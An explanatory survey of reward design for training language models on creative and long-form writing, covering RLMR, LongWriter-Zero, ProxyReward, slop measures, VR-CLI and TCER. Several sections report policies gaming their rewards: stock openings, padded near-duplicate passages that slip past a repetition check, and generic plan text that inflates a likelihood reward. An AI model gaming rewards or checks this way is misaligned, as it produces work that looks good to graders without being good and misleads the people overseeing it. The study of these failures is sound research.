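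One of the team's test prompts asks for a three-line poem about lotus root, in the style of a given poem, without using the words "lotus root". A program can count the lines and search for the forbidden words, but someone has to judge whether the style matches. A program can also confirm that a letter opens with a required sentence, but it can't confirm that a message from a chief executive is "concise".

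RLMR uses a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check both kinds of constraint. The model's instructions include a slot for a program's count of words, length or frequency. The model must accept the program's result if there is one, and otherwise judges for itself. The compliance check therefore relies partly on another LLM judge, and Liao and colleagues don't report how often the check is right.

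The table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses on WritingBench. WriteEval is the team's own set of 890 prompts. Claude Opus 4 compared each WriteEval response with the one experts had picked from the responses of six strong models, which explains the low win rates. ComplexBench tests whether models can follow combined constraints, and IFEval tests whether they follow instructions that a program can verify, such as word counts and keywords.

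| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Compliance only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR, without filtering groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The IFEval column is the most trustworthy because no judge's taste affects it. Training on quality alone lowered the IFEval score, even though it produced the highest quality reward. The policy's texts had grown to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes length limits hard to meet. Training on compliance alone raised the ComplexBench score by nine points, but it slightly lowered the IFEval score and made the writing worse. That policy may have learned what the checking model accepts more than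 how to follow the rules.

RLMR did best on both writing measures, but the full method also discards groups in which all the scores are very high, all are very low or every text breaks a rule. Without this filter, its WritingBench score is only 0.21 above that of simple averaging. Most of the remaining gain may come from the filter, if the averaging run didn't use it too.

The human results are harder to interpret. On 200 prompts, evaluators preferred RLMR to the quality-only model 45.5% of the time and to the averaging model 33.5% of the time, with the rest ties or losses. Neither figure matches the 72.75% win rate in the abstract, which Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat in the version published by the AAAI conference.

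### LongWriter-Zero: length, quality and format

Length matters more when a user wants an 8,000-word report, because models asked for very long texts often repeat or contradict themselves or drift off topic. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model for such requests without showing it any sample responses. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, continued its pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, and ran 150 steps of GRPO. They allowed outputs of up to 14,000 tokens and removed the usual penalty for diverging from the original model.

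For the length reward, another language model predicts a suitable range from the request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range earns 1. A shorter one earns its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would earn 0.5. Above the range, the reward falls linearly to zero at a maximum length. If that maximum were 12,000 words, an essay 1,000 words over the range would earn 0.89, while one 1,000 words under it would earn 0.63. A policy that cannot reliably hit the range would therefore earn more by writing too much than too little.

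A response's words can be counted exactly, but the target range they are compared with is often a guess. The instructions for predicting the range suggest 800 to 1,000 words for "a high school essay" and 2,000 to 2,200 for a request for "at least 2,000 words". A 3,000-word response to the second request would satisfy it but still lose some of its reward.

The quality reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on human-labeled preferences. The format reward checks that the output has one planning section followed by one answer, and it penalizes repetition, since copying a paragraph with small changes is an easy way to reach a word count. Wu and colleagues convert the quality, length and format rewards into advantages within the group, put them on the same scale from −1 to 1, and average them. A story with +1 for quality, −0.5 for length and +0.5 for format averages about +0.33, so training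 reinforces it despite its length. RLMR would penalize the story for breaking a word limit however good it was.

LongWriter-Zero scored 8.69 on WritingBench, about level with the much larger Qwen3-235B at 8.68. It also led Arena-Write, the team's own set of 100 prompts, with an Elo rating of 1447 against 1343 for its nearest rivals. A version without extra pretraining reached 1221, and removing the planning section as well lowered the rating to 668. The team reports no run without the length or format reward, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

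The model was weakest in literature and art, scoring 8.4, compared with 8.7 for Qwen3-235B and 8.6 for both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It led or tied in the other five areas, which include business, law and education. This would make sense if length and structure matter more in a business plan than in a story, but gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 for one model are weak evidence.

Arena-Write's judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which the team had built the quality reward, so the judge and the reward may share preferences. GPT-4.1, which comes from a different company, also preferred LongWriter-Zero to each of six rivals at least 62% of the time. Three human annotators compared it with two of those rivals and favored it overall, though they declared more ties and its win rate was lower.

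### What LongWriter-Zero learned to exploit

Wu and colleagues report several tricks their model learned. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", which the quality model reliably scored well. It added sophisticated-sounding words where they weren't needed. It also padded its texts with near-copies of earlier passages, changed enough to get past the repetition check. Stronger checks reduced these tricks but didn't eliminate them.

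The padding shows that an exact measure can create a new problem. The length reward encourages the policy to add words, so the repetition check is needed to catch those that add nothing. The check can count repeated phrases, but it can miss a paragraph that restates an earlier one in different words.

One of the printed examples is a ghost story. The user asked for 400 words with "clear logic", and the story comes to about 385, well within the usual 10% tolerance. But it contradicts itself, even though the model's plan included a check for logical inconsistencies. In the first paragraph, the narrator remembers her mother rocking her to sleep and humming lullabies, and in the second, her mother died giving birth to her. None of the countable rewards would detect this contradiction. The story also contains seven similes introduced by "like", including footsteps like gunshots and silence that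 falls like a guillotine.

LongWriter-Zero's rewards also never compare a story with one that a person wrote, as RL-XAR and POLARIS do for long fiction.

### ProxyReward: can a reader answer questions from the text?

A text can be the right length and still say very little. In *From General to Targeted Rewards*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reward content with something like a reading test. GPT-4o mini wrote 9,271 questions that call for long answers, across 40 subject areas, and about 15 true-or-false statements for each question. When the policy answers a question, GPT-4o mini uses only that answer to mark each statement true, false or not mentioned. The reward, called ProxyReward, is the share of these marks that match the answer key.

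For a question about the history of lighthouses, a statement might be that a certain type of lens made lamps visible from much farther away. If 9 of 15 marks match the key, the answer earns 0.6. The policy writes several answers to each question, and the team trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

This is a narrower task for a judge than deciding whether an answer is good, but the method still relies on a judge at two points. GPT-4o mini wrote the key from its own knowledge, and the method includes no human check of the key, so an answer that repeats one of GPT-4o mini's mistakes would earn credit. Most of the statements are meant to be true, so an answer can also score well by asserting as many relevant things as possible, whether or not it explains them.

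The team tested the trained models on ProxyQA, a benchmark of the same kind with questions and answers prepared by people. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25.0% to 30.1% and Qwen2.5-7B from 32.4% to 35.1%. Training with a general LLM judge, which scored accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness from 1 to 10, lowered their scores to 23.4% and 25.7%. That judge was a weak baseline, though, because it gave one small model's answers an average of 99%, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

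ProxyQA measures nearly the same thing as the reward, so these results show that the models learned to include more of the expected information, but not that readers would prefer the answers. Guo and colleagues designed the method for informative writing, and fiction would need different questions. One could ask whether a story says that the keeper's brother drowned, but a plot summary would pass as easily as a moving scene.

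### Counting the signs of bad prose

Even if no formula captures good prose, one might capture bad prose. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI text. They sorted the answers into seven faults under three themes:

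| Theme | Faults |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Too little substance for the length; irrelevance |
| Quality of the information | Factual errors; bias |
| Style | Repetitive or formulaic structure; incoherence; unsuitable tone, including wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary |

Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries, some of them written by people. Between any two editors, 64% to 80% of the highlighted passages overlapped. But the editors didn't agree on which texts were slop overall. Pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on factual errors and bias than on structure and tone.

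Programs can count some of these faults, including repetition, sentence length and long words, but relevance and coherence have no reliable automatic measure. Shaib and colleagues trained simple statistical models on many countable features to predict the editors' overall verdicts. When given one text the editors had labeled slop and one they hadn't, the best model ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That model used only features of sentence structure, and adding vocabulary and the other automatic measures made the predictions worse.

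Language models did no better with the editors' own guide. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled about 35%, and the models' agreement with the editors was close to zero. The editors also barely agreed with one another on this label, so the result is weak evidence about the models.

The test on individual passages is more damaging. When the team asked GPT-5 to look for one fault at a time, the editors had marked that fault in only 16% of the text it marked, and it found just 3% of what they had marked. The team notes that GPT-5 largely agreed with the editors about which articles contained a fault, but flagging articles at random would have done about as well, because the editors had marked something in 82% of them.

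None of these texts were stories, and the signs of slop differed even between the two kinds of text the editors read. Irrelevance, thin content and poor tone mattered most in the news articles, while factual errors and bad structure mattered most in the short answers. A slop score built for news could therefore work poorly for fiction, where a digression or an unreliable claim may be deliberate.

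### A fixed list of tells beside a judge

A blogger who drafts essays with Claude ran a small experiment in which a language-model judge chose the best of five versions of a paragraph. The blogger thought its choice was worse than the original. The blogger then compared human-written text with a model's rewrites, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the judge chose it in only 5%. The two can have agreed on at most 15% of the pairs. Random choices would have agreed on about half, so the judge was consistently biased toward the model's style.

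The blogger replaced this judge with two graders. One is a program that counts matches with a fixed list of words and patterns typical of AI prose. The other is a panel of language models, each looking for one kind of flaw in the reasoning. A model then revised each paragraph in response to both graders, and after about six rounds the number of matches was usually close to zero.

In another blind test, on 40 new paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the revised text to a single rewrite by a strong model, and chose the revised text about as often as the human original. This is a large change from 90%, but the blogger was the only judge and recognized some of the originals. The program, the critics and the repeated revision were also introduced together, so the improvement can't be credited to the list alone. The blogger found the revised sample paragraph a bit flat.

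This list probably worked as well as it did because no model was trained against it. A policy that loses points for a stock phrase can switch to a similar phrase that isn't on the list. If LongWriter-Zero had been trained against a list that included "Early morning", it might have opened its stories at dusk instead.

### Why a text can pass every check and still be dull

Suppose the lighthouse story must have three scenes, stay under 1,000 words and avoid 40 stock phrases. If all four stories in a group comply, the checks give them all the same score. To separate the vivid story from the dull one, both RLMR and LongWriter-Zero use a reward model trained on people's choices, with the weaknesses that such models have.

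The checks do make that reward model safer to train against, because they block some of the easiest ways to exploit it. Tencent's policy kept writing longer texts when trained with a quality reward alone, but RLMR kept the length under control. A check can also guarantee something that matters to the user, such as a slogan that fits on the poster. But checks, like Kimi K2's written bans, work only on known faults, and what is a fault in one text may be good in another. For example, a program that penalizes repeated sentences would penalize a refrain as well as padding.

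In one of Tencent's own examples, a letter that followed the instructions scored lower than one that didn't. A doctor wanted a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specified the first and last sentences of the body word for word. The policy trained on the average of the two rewards included both sentences, but its letter read like a template and scored 2 points. The policy trained on quality alone left out the required opening and scored 3.

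RLMR's letter contained both sentences and scored 4. It also included headings from the request, such as "Salutation" and "Body", and ended with a note describing the letter as full of warmth and care. The doctor would have to delete the headings and the note before sending the letter, but the prompt did not forbid them.

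## VR-CLI: rewarding plans that make the real next chapter more likely

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) train a policy to plan the next chapter of a published novel. The reward measures how much the plan helps a fixed language model predict the chapter the novelist wrote, so it doesn't require a reward model trained on people's choices. They call the task Next-Chapter Prediction and the reward Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI).

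### From a novel to a plan

The novels average 139,000 tokens, so the team condensed each one. For every chapter, the policy receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, sheets describing the three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the sketch, the summary and the character sheets. The synopsis came from SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, and is about 7% as long as the chapter.

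In a novel about the lighthouse keeper, the synopsis might say that his brother returns and the two quarrel. The policy reasons about this material and produces a more detailed plan. In that plan, the brother might want money, and the keeper might let the lamp go out while they argue. A second copy of the model, the story generator, can then write the chapter from the condensed material and the plan.

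Training changes only the policy. The generator doesn't have to write a chapter during training, because the reward depends on how well it predicts the author's chapter.

### Perplexity and the reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To see how well it predicts an existing chapter, researchers feed it the author's text and record the probability it gave to each token the author used. They could multiply these probabilities together, but for long texts the product can shrink to almost nothing, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over the tokens:

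perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had given each 1/4. A perplexity of 20 means that the author's next token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

VR-CLI compares the perplexity of the author's chapter with and without the plan:

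improvement = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100

If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19, the improvement is 5%. The average log-probability per token rises by ln 20 − ln 19, or about 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each of the author's tokens becomes about 5% more probable on average. These gains multiply, so a chapter of 2,500 tokens becomes more than 10^55 times as probable.

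The team converts the improvement into a reward in four steps:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The fall from 20 to 19 therefore earns the full reward, as would a fall to 19.6. The thresholds are low because useful plans are rare at first. Before training, the 7B model's plans made the author's chapter slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%.

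GRPO makes the lowest threshold matter a lot. The policy writes 16 plans per chapter, and if one improves the prediction by 0.06% while the others don't help, only that plan gets a reward, of 0.5. Its advantage is +3.87, the same as for an improvement of 0.9%. This helps the policy start learning, but early training can also strongly reinforce plans that barely help.

### Thirty recent novels

Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published in or after 2024, including Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods* and Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*. They chose popular or acclaimed books that SuperSummary covered, and left out sequels and retellings. They trained the policy on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the books, used 162 chapters from four others to choose its best version, and tested it on 181 chapters from the last four.

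The books had to be recent because a model trained on a novel may have memorized parts of it. A plan could then raise the probability of the real chapter just by identifying the book. Llama's training data ended in December 2023. The Qwen 2.5 models used for the policy and generator came out during 2024, so their training data could have included some of the books, but the team found little evidence of this.

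The team trained policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared the resulting chapters with those from three baselines. The generator worked without a plan in the first, used a plan from the untrained policy in the second, and was fine-tuned directly on the novelists' chapters in the third. The fine-tuned generator repeated itself badly, and readers strongly preferred the other methods even after the team cut the most obvious repetitions. Twenty-two novels were probably too few for that kind of training.

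### What readers preferred

The team recruited readers who worked in creative writing through the website Prolific. For each comparison, one reader spent about half an hour reading the condensed material and two versions of the chapter. Each pair of methods had 20 comparisons. The table shows how often readers preferred the chapter written from a trained plan, leaving out ties.

| Criterion | 7B, against no plan | 7B, against untrained plan | 3B, against no plan | 3B, against untrained plan |
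|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 69.2% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| Development | 52.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 42.9% |

The 76.5% comes from 13 wins, 4 losses and 3 ties. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. The comparison with untrained plans is a better test of the reward, because both chapters had a plan and only one of the policies had been trained. The trained policy won that comparison 11 to 6, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. So there is only weak evidence that VR-CLI improved the chapters beyond the benefit of having a plan.

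It is also odd that the 7B model's largest gains over no plan were in creativity and language. One would expect a better plan to help the plot most, and the same untrained generator wrote the prose in both cases. The language scores deserve the least trust. When three readers judged the same 20 pairs in a preliminary check, their agreement was 0.06 on language and 0.21 on overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

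In early tests, readers always preferred the author's real chapter to anything the models wrote, so the team left the real chapter out of the main comparisons.

The results by genre are for the 7B model:

| Genre | Improvement, untrained plan | Improvement, trained plan | Preferred to no plan | Preferred to untrained plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 100% | 75% |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 50% | 60% |
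| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 50% | 60% |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 75% | 62.5% |

Gurung and Lapata report in their abstract that the effect is more pronounced in science fiction and fantasy. Their results support this for science fiction, though some of the genre figures are based on as few as five comparisons. In fantasy, readers were evenly split between a trained plan and no plan, and training raised the improvement score less than in any other genre.

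The smaller 3B model learned much less. Even after training, its plans made the author's chapter slightly harder to predict in every genre except science fiction.

The team's main evidence that likelihood is related to quality is a correlation across 60 comparisons of the 7B models. The more a plan raised the likelihood of the real next chapter, the more readers tended to prefer the chapter written with it. The rank correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. This is unlikely to be chance, but the relationship is loose, and many plans that scored well must have led to chapters that readers liked less.

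### Plans that would fit any chapter

One of the trained 7B model's plans for *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls* improved the prediction of the real chapter by 2.58%, enough for the full reward. The plan's closing summary skipped to the end of the novel, then repeated many times that the chapter ended with a sense of closure or satisfaction, and included a line about readers having enjoyed the story. The untrained model's plan for the same chapter had a garbled opening but then described the events scene by scene. It improved the prediction by only 1.50%, which would have earned a reward of 0.9.

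The trained policy also copied more. About 70% of the three-word sequences in its reasoning came from the material it had been given, compared with 39% before training. The generator already had that material, so copying it added no information. But repeating the relevant parts just before the chapter may have made the generator rely on them more, which would raise the reward even if the plan was no better.

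Gurung and Lapata noticed the repetition and suggested training on more books or penalizing drift from the original model more heavily. They had set the penalty's weight at 0.000001, compared with a common default of 0.05, because they believed their reward was robust enough to need only a weak penalty.

In December 2025, a follow-up addressed the problem through the reward. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, concluded that the policy had learned to produce generic writing advice, such as that the chapter is interesting. If such advice makes one published chapter easier to predict, it probably does the same for others, perhaps by steering the generator away from its usual style and towards that of a novel. The new reward therefore subtracts half of whatever the plan does for an unrelated chapter:

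reward = improvement for the real chapter − 0.5 × improvement for a random chapter from another book

Suppose a generic plan improves the prediction of both the real next chapter and an unrelated chapter by 2%, while a specific plan improves the prediction of the real chapter by 1.5% and makes the unrelated one 0.5% harder to predict. Under the original thresholds, the generic plan would score 1 and the specific plan 0.9. The contrastive reward subtracts half the improvement on the unrelated chapter, so the generic plan scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the specific plan scores 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. All the plans in a group are tested on the same unrelated chapter, which keeps their scores comparable.

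The contrastive reward made the plans much more varied. The ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136 in the final plans, and from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning before them. In one chapter of *The God of the Woods*, a police officer questions a woman called Louise. The model trained with the original reward wrote a plan that ended this chapter several times over and included a promise that the reader would be eager to know more. In the plan from the model trained with the contrastive reward, the officer repeats an accusation against Louise, who answers sarcastically and worries about her brother, though the plan still ends with a promise to set the stage for further revelations.

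The contrastive term clearly improved the plans, but it's unknown whether it also improved the chapters, because Gurung and colleagues didn't ask readers to compare chapters produced under the two rewards. Generic advice still gets a little reward, since a plan that helps every chapter equally is rewarded for half of its improvement.

### Reasoning in fewer words

The follow-up's main aim was to reduce the compute this training needs. Its method, LiteReason, lets the policy replace some of its written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which the model feeds strings of numbers back into itself without turning them into words. The table shows the 7B model's average results on the test chapters, scored by the contrastive reward.

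| Policy | Contrastive improvement | Tokens per plan, including reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.067 | 832 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.666 | 721 |
| LiteReason | 0.478 | 193 |

LiteReason achieved 69% of the gain from ordinary training and generated about half as many tokens during training. On a separate test of detecting whether a story contains a plot hole, it answered correctly 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.7% for ordinary training and 57.3% for the untrained model.

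Readers with creative-writing jobs again compared chapters, 20 times for each pair of methods. They ranked ordinary training first and LiteReason second, with the untrained model and two other latent methods some way behind. That order largely matches the contrastive scores, which modestly strengthens the case for using likelihood as a proxy. It also suggests that ordinary training improves the chapters more than the first study's 11 wins and 6 losses could establish. The saving from latent steps makes the policy's work harder to check, though, because people can read the final plan but not those steps.

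### How far the reward is verifiable

VR-CLI uses no judge during training. Anyone with the same generator, chapter and plan can recompute the reward and get the same number. Repeating the whole experiment is harder because copyright prevents the team from releasing the dataset or the trained models, but they did release their code and the list of books.

A program can verify only how predictable the author's chapter became. Gurung and Lapata openly assume that raising this predictability leads to better writing, and they test the assumption with reader comparisons. Human judgment enters mainly through the author's chapter, but also through the choice of acclaimed books and through the synopses, whose writers decided which events mattered.

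Because the reward applies to the plan, nobody has to judge the generated prose, and the policy can't raise its score by padding a chapter or filling it with similes. The text being predicted is fixed, which is an important safeguard. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), rewarding the likelihood of a model's own responses made them longer, more repetitive and much worse. But training the planner doesn't improve the generator's prose. If the generator opens every scene with the weather, a better plan may not stop it. Gurung and Lapata suggest pairing a small planner with a stronger generator, which would help if the stronger model also writes better sentences.

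The reward also needs a chapter that somebody has already written, so it can't score a new story. Gurung and Lapata acknowledge this and propose using the reward to compare planning models on existing books without paying for human ratings.

A story could continue in many ways, but the reward depends on only one of them. If the author has the keeper forgive his brother, a plan in which the keeper locks him out will probably earn nothing, even if it would have led to a better chapter. The synopsis reduces this problem by giving the policy a rough outline of what happens, so that it only has to work out the details. But this also means someone else has already made many of the decisions a novelist would have to make.

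*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* defends rewards of this type because they measure support for one continuation without assuming that it is the only valid story. The formula makes no such assumption, but GRPO compares plans with one another during training, and an equally good plan for a different chapter will usually score lower than one closer to the author's chapter.

Predictability is a questionable target for fiction in another way. Perplexity gives every token equal weight, so a line that readers remember counts no more than any other line of the same length. A plan can easily make names, places and stock phrases more likely, but to make an original image more likely, the policy would have to guess it. Training might therefore teach the policy what is foreseeable about good novels but not what is original. The readers' judgments of creativity don't settle this,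 because readers favored trained 7B plans over untrained ones 12 to 5 but untrained 3B plans over trained ones 8 to 5.

### Likelihood rewards for other kinds of writing

Gurung and Lapata planned to apply VR-CLI to long summaries and answers to questions. Other researchers have since tested related rewards on various kinds of text. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several variants on mathematics and on long answers that no program could check. Only the log-probability of the reference answer, from which perplexity is calculated, worked well in every setting.

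In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a 3B model learned to predict what a person said next in a conversation. Training it on the likelihood of the real replies raised their mean log-probability from −3.56 to −1.24. Training it with an LLM judge made the real replies much less likely, and the model became wordy and overly agreeable, which the judge rewarded. Likelihood is the better reward for predicting people, but it may be less suitable for fiction because it favors predictable replies, and good dialogue often depends on a character saying something unexpected.

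Poetry is the closest of these tests to creative writing, and the likelihood reward did poorly on it. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) used a likelihood reward as one of its baselines, and *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) traces such rewards to Gurung and Lapata's work. The table shows the results for 3B models, with poems scored out of 100 and also compared with an expert's poem.

| Training | Score | Wins against the expert's poem |
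|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 0.4% |
| Likelihood reward | 51.1 | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on expert poems | 57.2 | 1.3% |
| RARO, the paper's own method | 74.1 | 21.9% |

A 1.5B model gained little more from the likelihood reward, rising from 36.4 to 38.0. The poetry task may leave too much open. A synopsis gives the policy most of what the next chapter contains, but two good poems on the same subject may have almost no lines in common. Reasoning that would lead to a good poem can therefore easily fail to make the expert's poem more likely.

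## TCER: rewarding a model by its own probabilities

VR-CLI uses probabilities to score plans, and it needs a chapter that a novelist has already written. A simpler reward would score a new story by the probability a language model assigns to its words. Such a reward is called "endogenous" because it comes from the model itself. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Peking University, Alibaba and Lanzhou University tried this on writing. They found that it pushes a policy towards stock phrasing and proposed a correction called TCER. The paper came out in April 2026 and appeared in the ACL conference proceedings in July.

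### Confidence as a reward in mathematics

The idea comes from mathematics training. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the model's own confidence as the only reward. Its accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, rose by 21.2 points after 10 or 20 training steps. This can work when the answers a model is most confident about are usually right.

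In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that such rewards mostly strengthen whatever the model already prefers. They trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. In longer runs, accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every setting they tried. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

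The policy failed in different ways depending on the reward formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words favors short answers, because each extra word lowers the product. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that advantage, but a policy can then raise its average by repeating words that are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues used the average for writing.

### Why the most probable word wins

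Wang and colleagues first tuned a model to predict the texts in a collection of good writing, then froze a copy of it to supply the rewards. If the frozen copy gives a word the probability p, the plain self-reward for that word is log p. This is at most zero, and is higher for more probable words.

Suppose a story has reached "The keeper climbed the", and the frozen copy gives "stairs" a probability of 0.5, "tower" 0.3 and "dark" 0.2. The rewards for these words are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The policy's expected reward is

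P(stairs) × (−0.69) + P(tower) × (−1.20) + P(dark) × (−1.61)

where each P is the probability that the policy chooses that word. A policy that matches the frozen copy exactly expects −1.03. Moving ten percentage points from "dark" to "stairs" raises this by 0.09, and moving the next ten raises it by the same amount. The formula is linear, so the gain never shrinks, and the maximum of −0.69 comes from choosing "stairs" every time. The same argument holds for any number of words.

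The policy therefore earns more reward by always choosing the most likely word than by matching the tuned model's writing, even when the good writers in the collection often chose another word. Training moves the policy toward that extreme but stops well before it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting templated, less varied text "triviality bias".

Image generators show a similar bias. *CANDOR* (2026) compared a model's images for the same prompt and found that the model's confidence was higher for simpler images (its correlation with complexity was about −0.75). When two images differed in correctness, the more correct one received higher confidence no more often than chance.

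### Rewarding what tuning changed

TCER also uses a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. If that copy gives a word the probability q, the reward becomes

reward = log p + k × (1 − p)^λ × log(p / q)

The log-ratio, log(p / q), is positive when tuning on good writing made the word more likely. The constant k sets the strength of the correction. The weight (1 − p)^λ shrinks the correction for words that the tuned model is already nearly sure of, and a larger λ shrinks it more. If tuning raises a word's probability from 0.30 to 0.90, the log-ratio is 1.10, but with λ at 2 the weight reduces it to 0.01.

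The table compares a common word with a distinctive one.

| | Common word | Distinctive word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before tuning | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Probability after tuning | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Plain self-reward | −0.105 | −1.609 |
| Weighted log-ratio, λ = 1 | 0.002 | 1.109 |
| TCER reward, k = 1 and λ = 1 | −0.103 | −0.500 |
| TCER reward, k = 3 and λ = 2 (the paper's settings) | −0.105 | +1.052 |

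Under the plain self-reward, the distinctive word earns 1.504 less than the other word. With λ at 1, each unit of k reduces that gap by 1.107, so the distinctive word earns more only when k exceeds about 1.36. Setting λ to 2 raises the threshold to about 1.70, well below the paper's k of 3.

"Distinctive" here means typical of the tuning texts, whether or not they are well written. If those texts overuse a phrase such as "a shiver ran down", tuning could also raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.20, and it would earn the same +1.05 as a fresh image. An unusual word that happens to be rare in the tuning texts would earn −2.94 if tuning lowered its probability from 0.40 to 0.20.

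The correction also leaves the reward linear. Both scoring models are frozen, so each word has a fixed reward at each point in the story, and the policy maximizes its expected reward by always picking the top-scoring word. With the paper's settings, a policy choosing between the two words in the table would do best by always writing the distinctive one. TCER changes which word scores highest, but variety still depends on limited training and on the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which the team gave a small weight of 0.001.

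Wang and colleagues argue in an appendix that TCER gives a higher reward to texts that mix predictable and less predictable words than to uniformly predictable ones. Their derivation leaves out the lower log-probabilities of the less predictable words and assumes that every log-ratio is positive. Neither step is valid in general, as the row for k = 1 and the word that fell to 0.20 show.

### Adding an existing text to the group

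A text's reward is the average over its tokens. For each prompt, the policy writes eight texts, and the team adds the prompt's existing text from the writing collection before computing GRPO's advantages. They say this reference text raises the group's mean reward, so trivial texts fall below it.

If the eight texts average 1.0 and the reference scores 1.9, the mean rises to 1.1, and a text scoring 1.05 goes from slightly above average to slightly below. But a reference that scored 0.1 would lower the mean to 0.9 and make trivial texts look better. The reference could score low because a person's prose may well be less predictable to the model than its own. The paper doesn't report how the reference texts scored.

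### Results on writing

The team trained for 1,000 steps. The table shows scores out of 100 in WritingBench's literature and arts domain for a Qwen model they tuned and two existing writing models.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Plain self-reward | TCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned on writing | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 70.6 | 69.6 | 74.2 |
| LongWriter-8B | 52.0 | 56.7 | 57.1 |

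Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0 before tuning, so ordinary training on good writing added 9.1 points and TCER added another 4.7. The final score is about the same as Qwen3-8B's 67.2. Qwen3-8B is a newer model of similar size that did not have this training.

The correction helps some models more than others. It turned a small loss into a gain for DeepWriter-8B, but for LongWriter-8B the plain self-reward accounted for 4.7 points of the 5.1-point gain. On a test that includes continuing long narratives, TCER barely changed the tuned Qwen model's score, from 85.8 to 86.4. DeepWriter-8B scored slightly higher on that test with the plain self-reward (86.9) than with TCER (86.2).

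Some of these gains are smaller than the differences between two evaluations of the same model. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), who built DeepWriter-8B, reported in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* that it scored 91.3 on LongBench-Write, a test of writing long texts. In the TCER paper, the same model scored 85.6 before further training and 87.3 after TCER. Both teams used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The TCER scores are averages of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed.

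Mathematics answers can be checked without relying on a judge's taste. Averaged over six mathematics tests, a tuned Qwen model scored 44.1, compared with 48.9 with the plain self-reward and 50.2 with TCER. A Llama model scored 30.9, 31.9 and 33.6, respectively. The correction seems to help a little in mathematics too, though correct answers there are poor evidence of good prose.

### Removing parts of the reward

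The team also trained versions of the tuned Qwen model with parts of the method missing. These are the scores in the literature domain:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full TCER | 67.8 |
| Without the reference text in the group | 66.6 |
| Without the correction (plain self-reward) | 64.6 |
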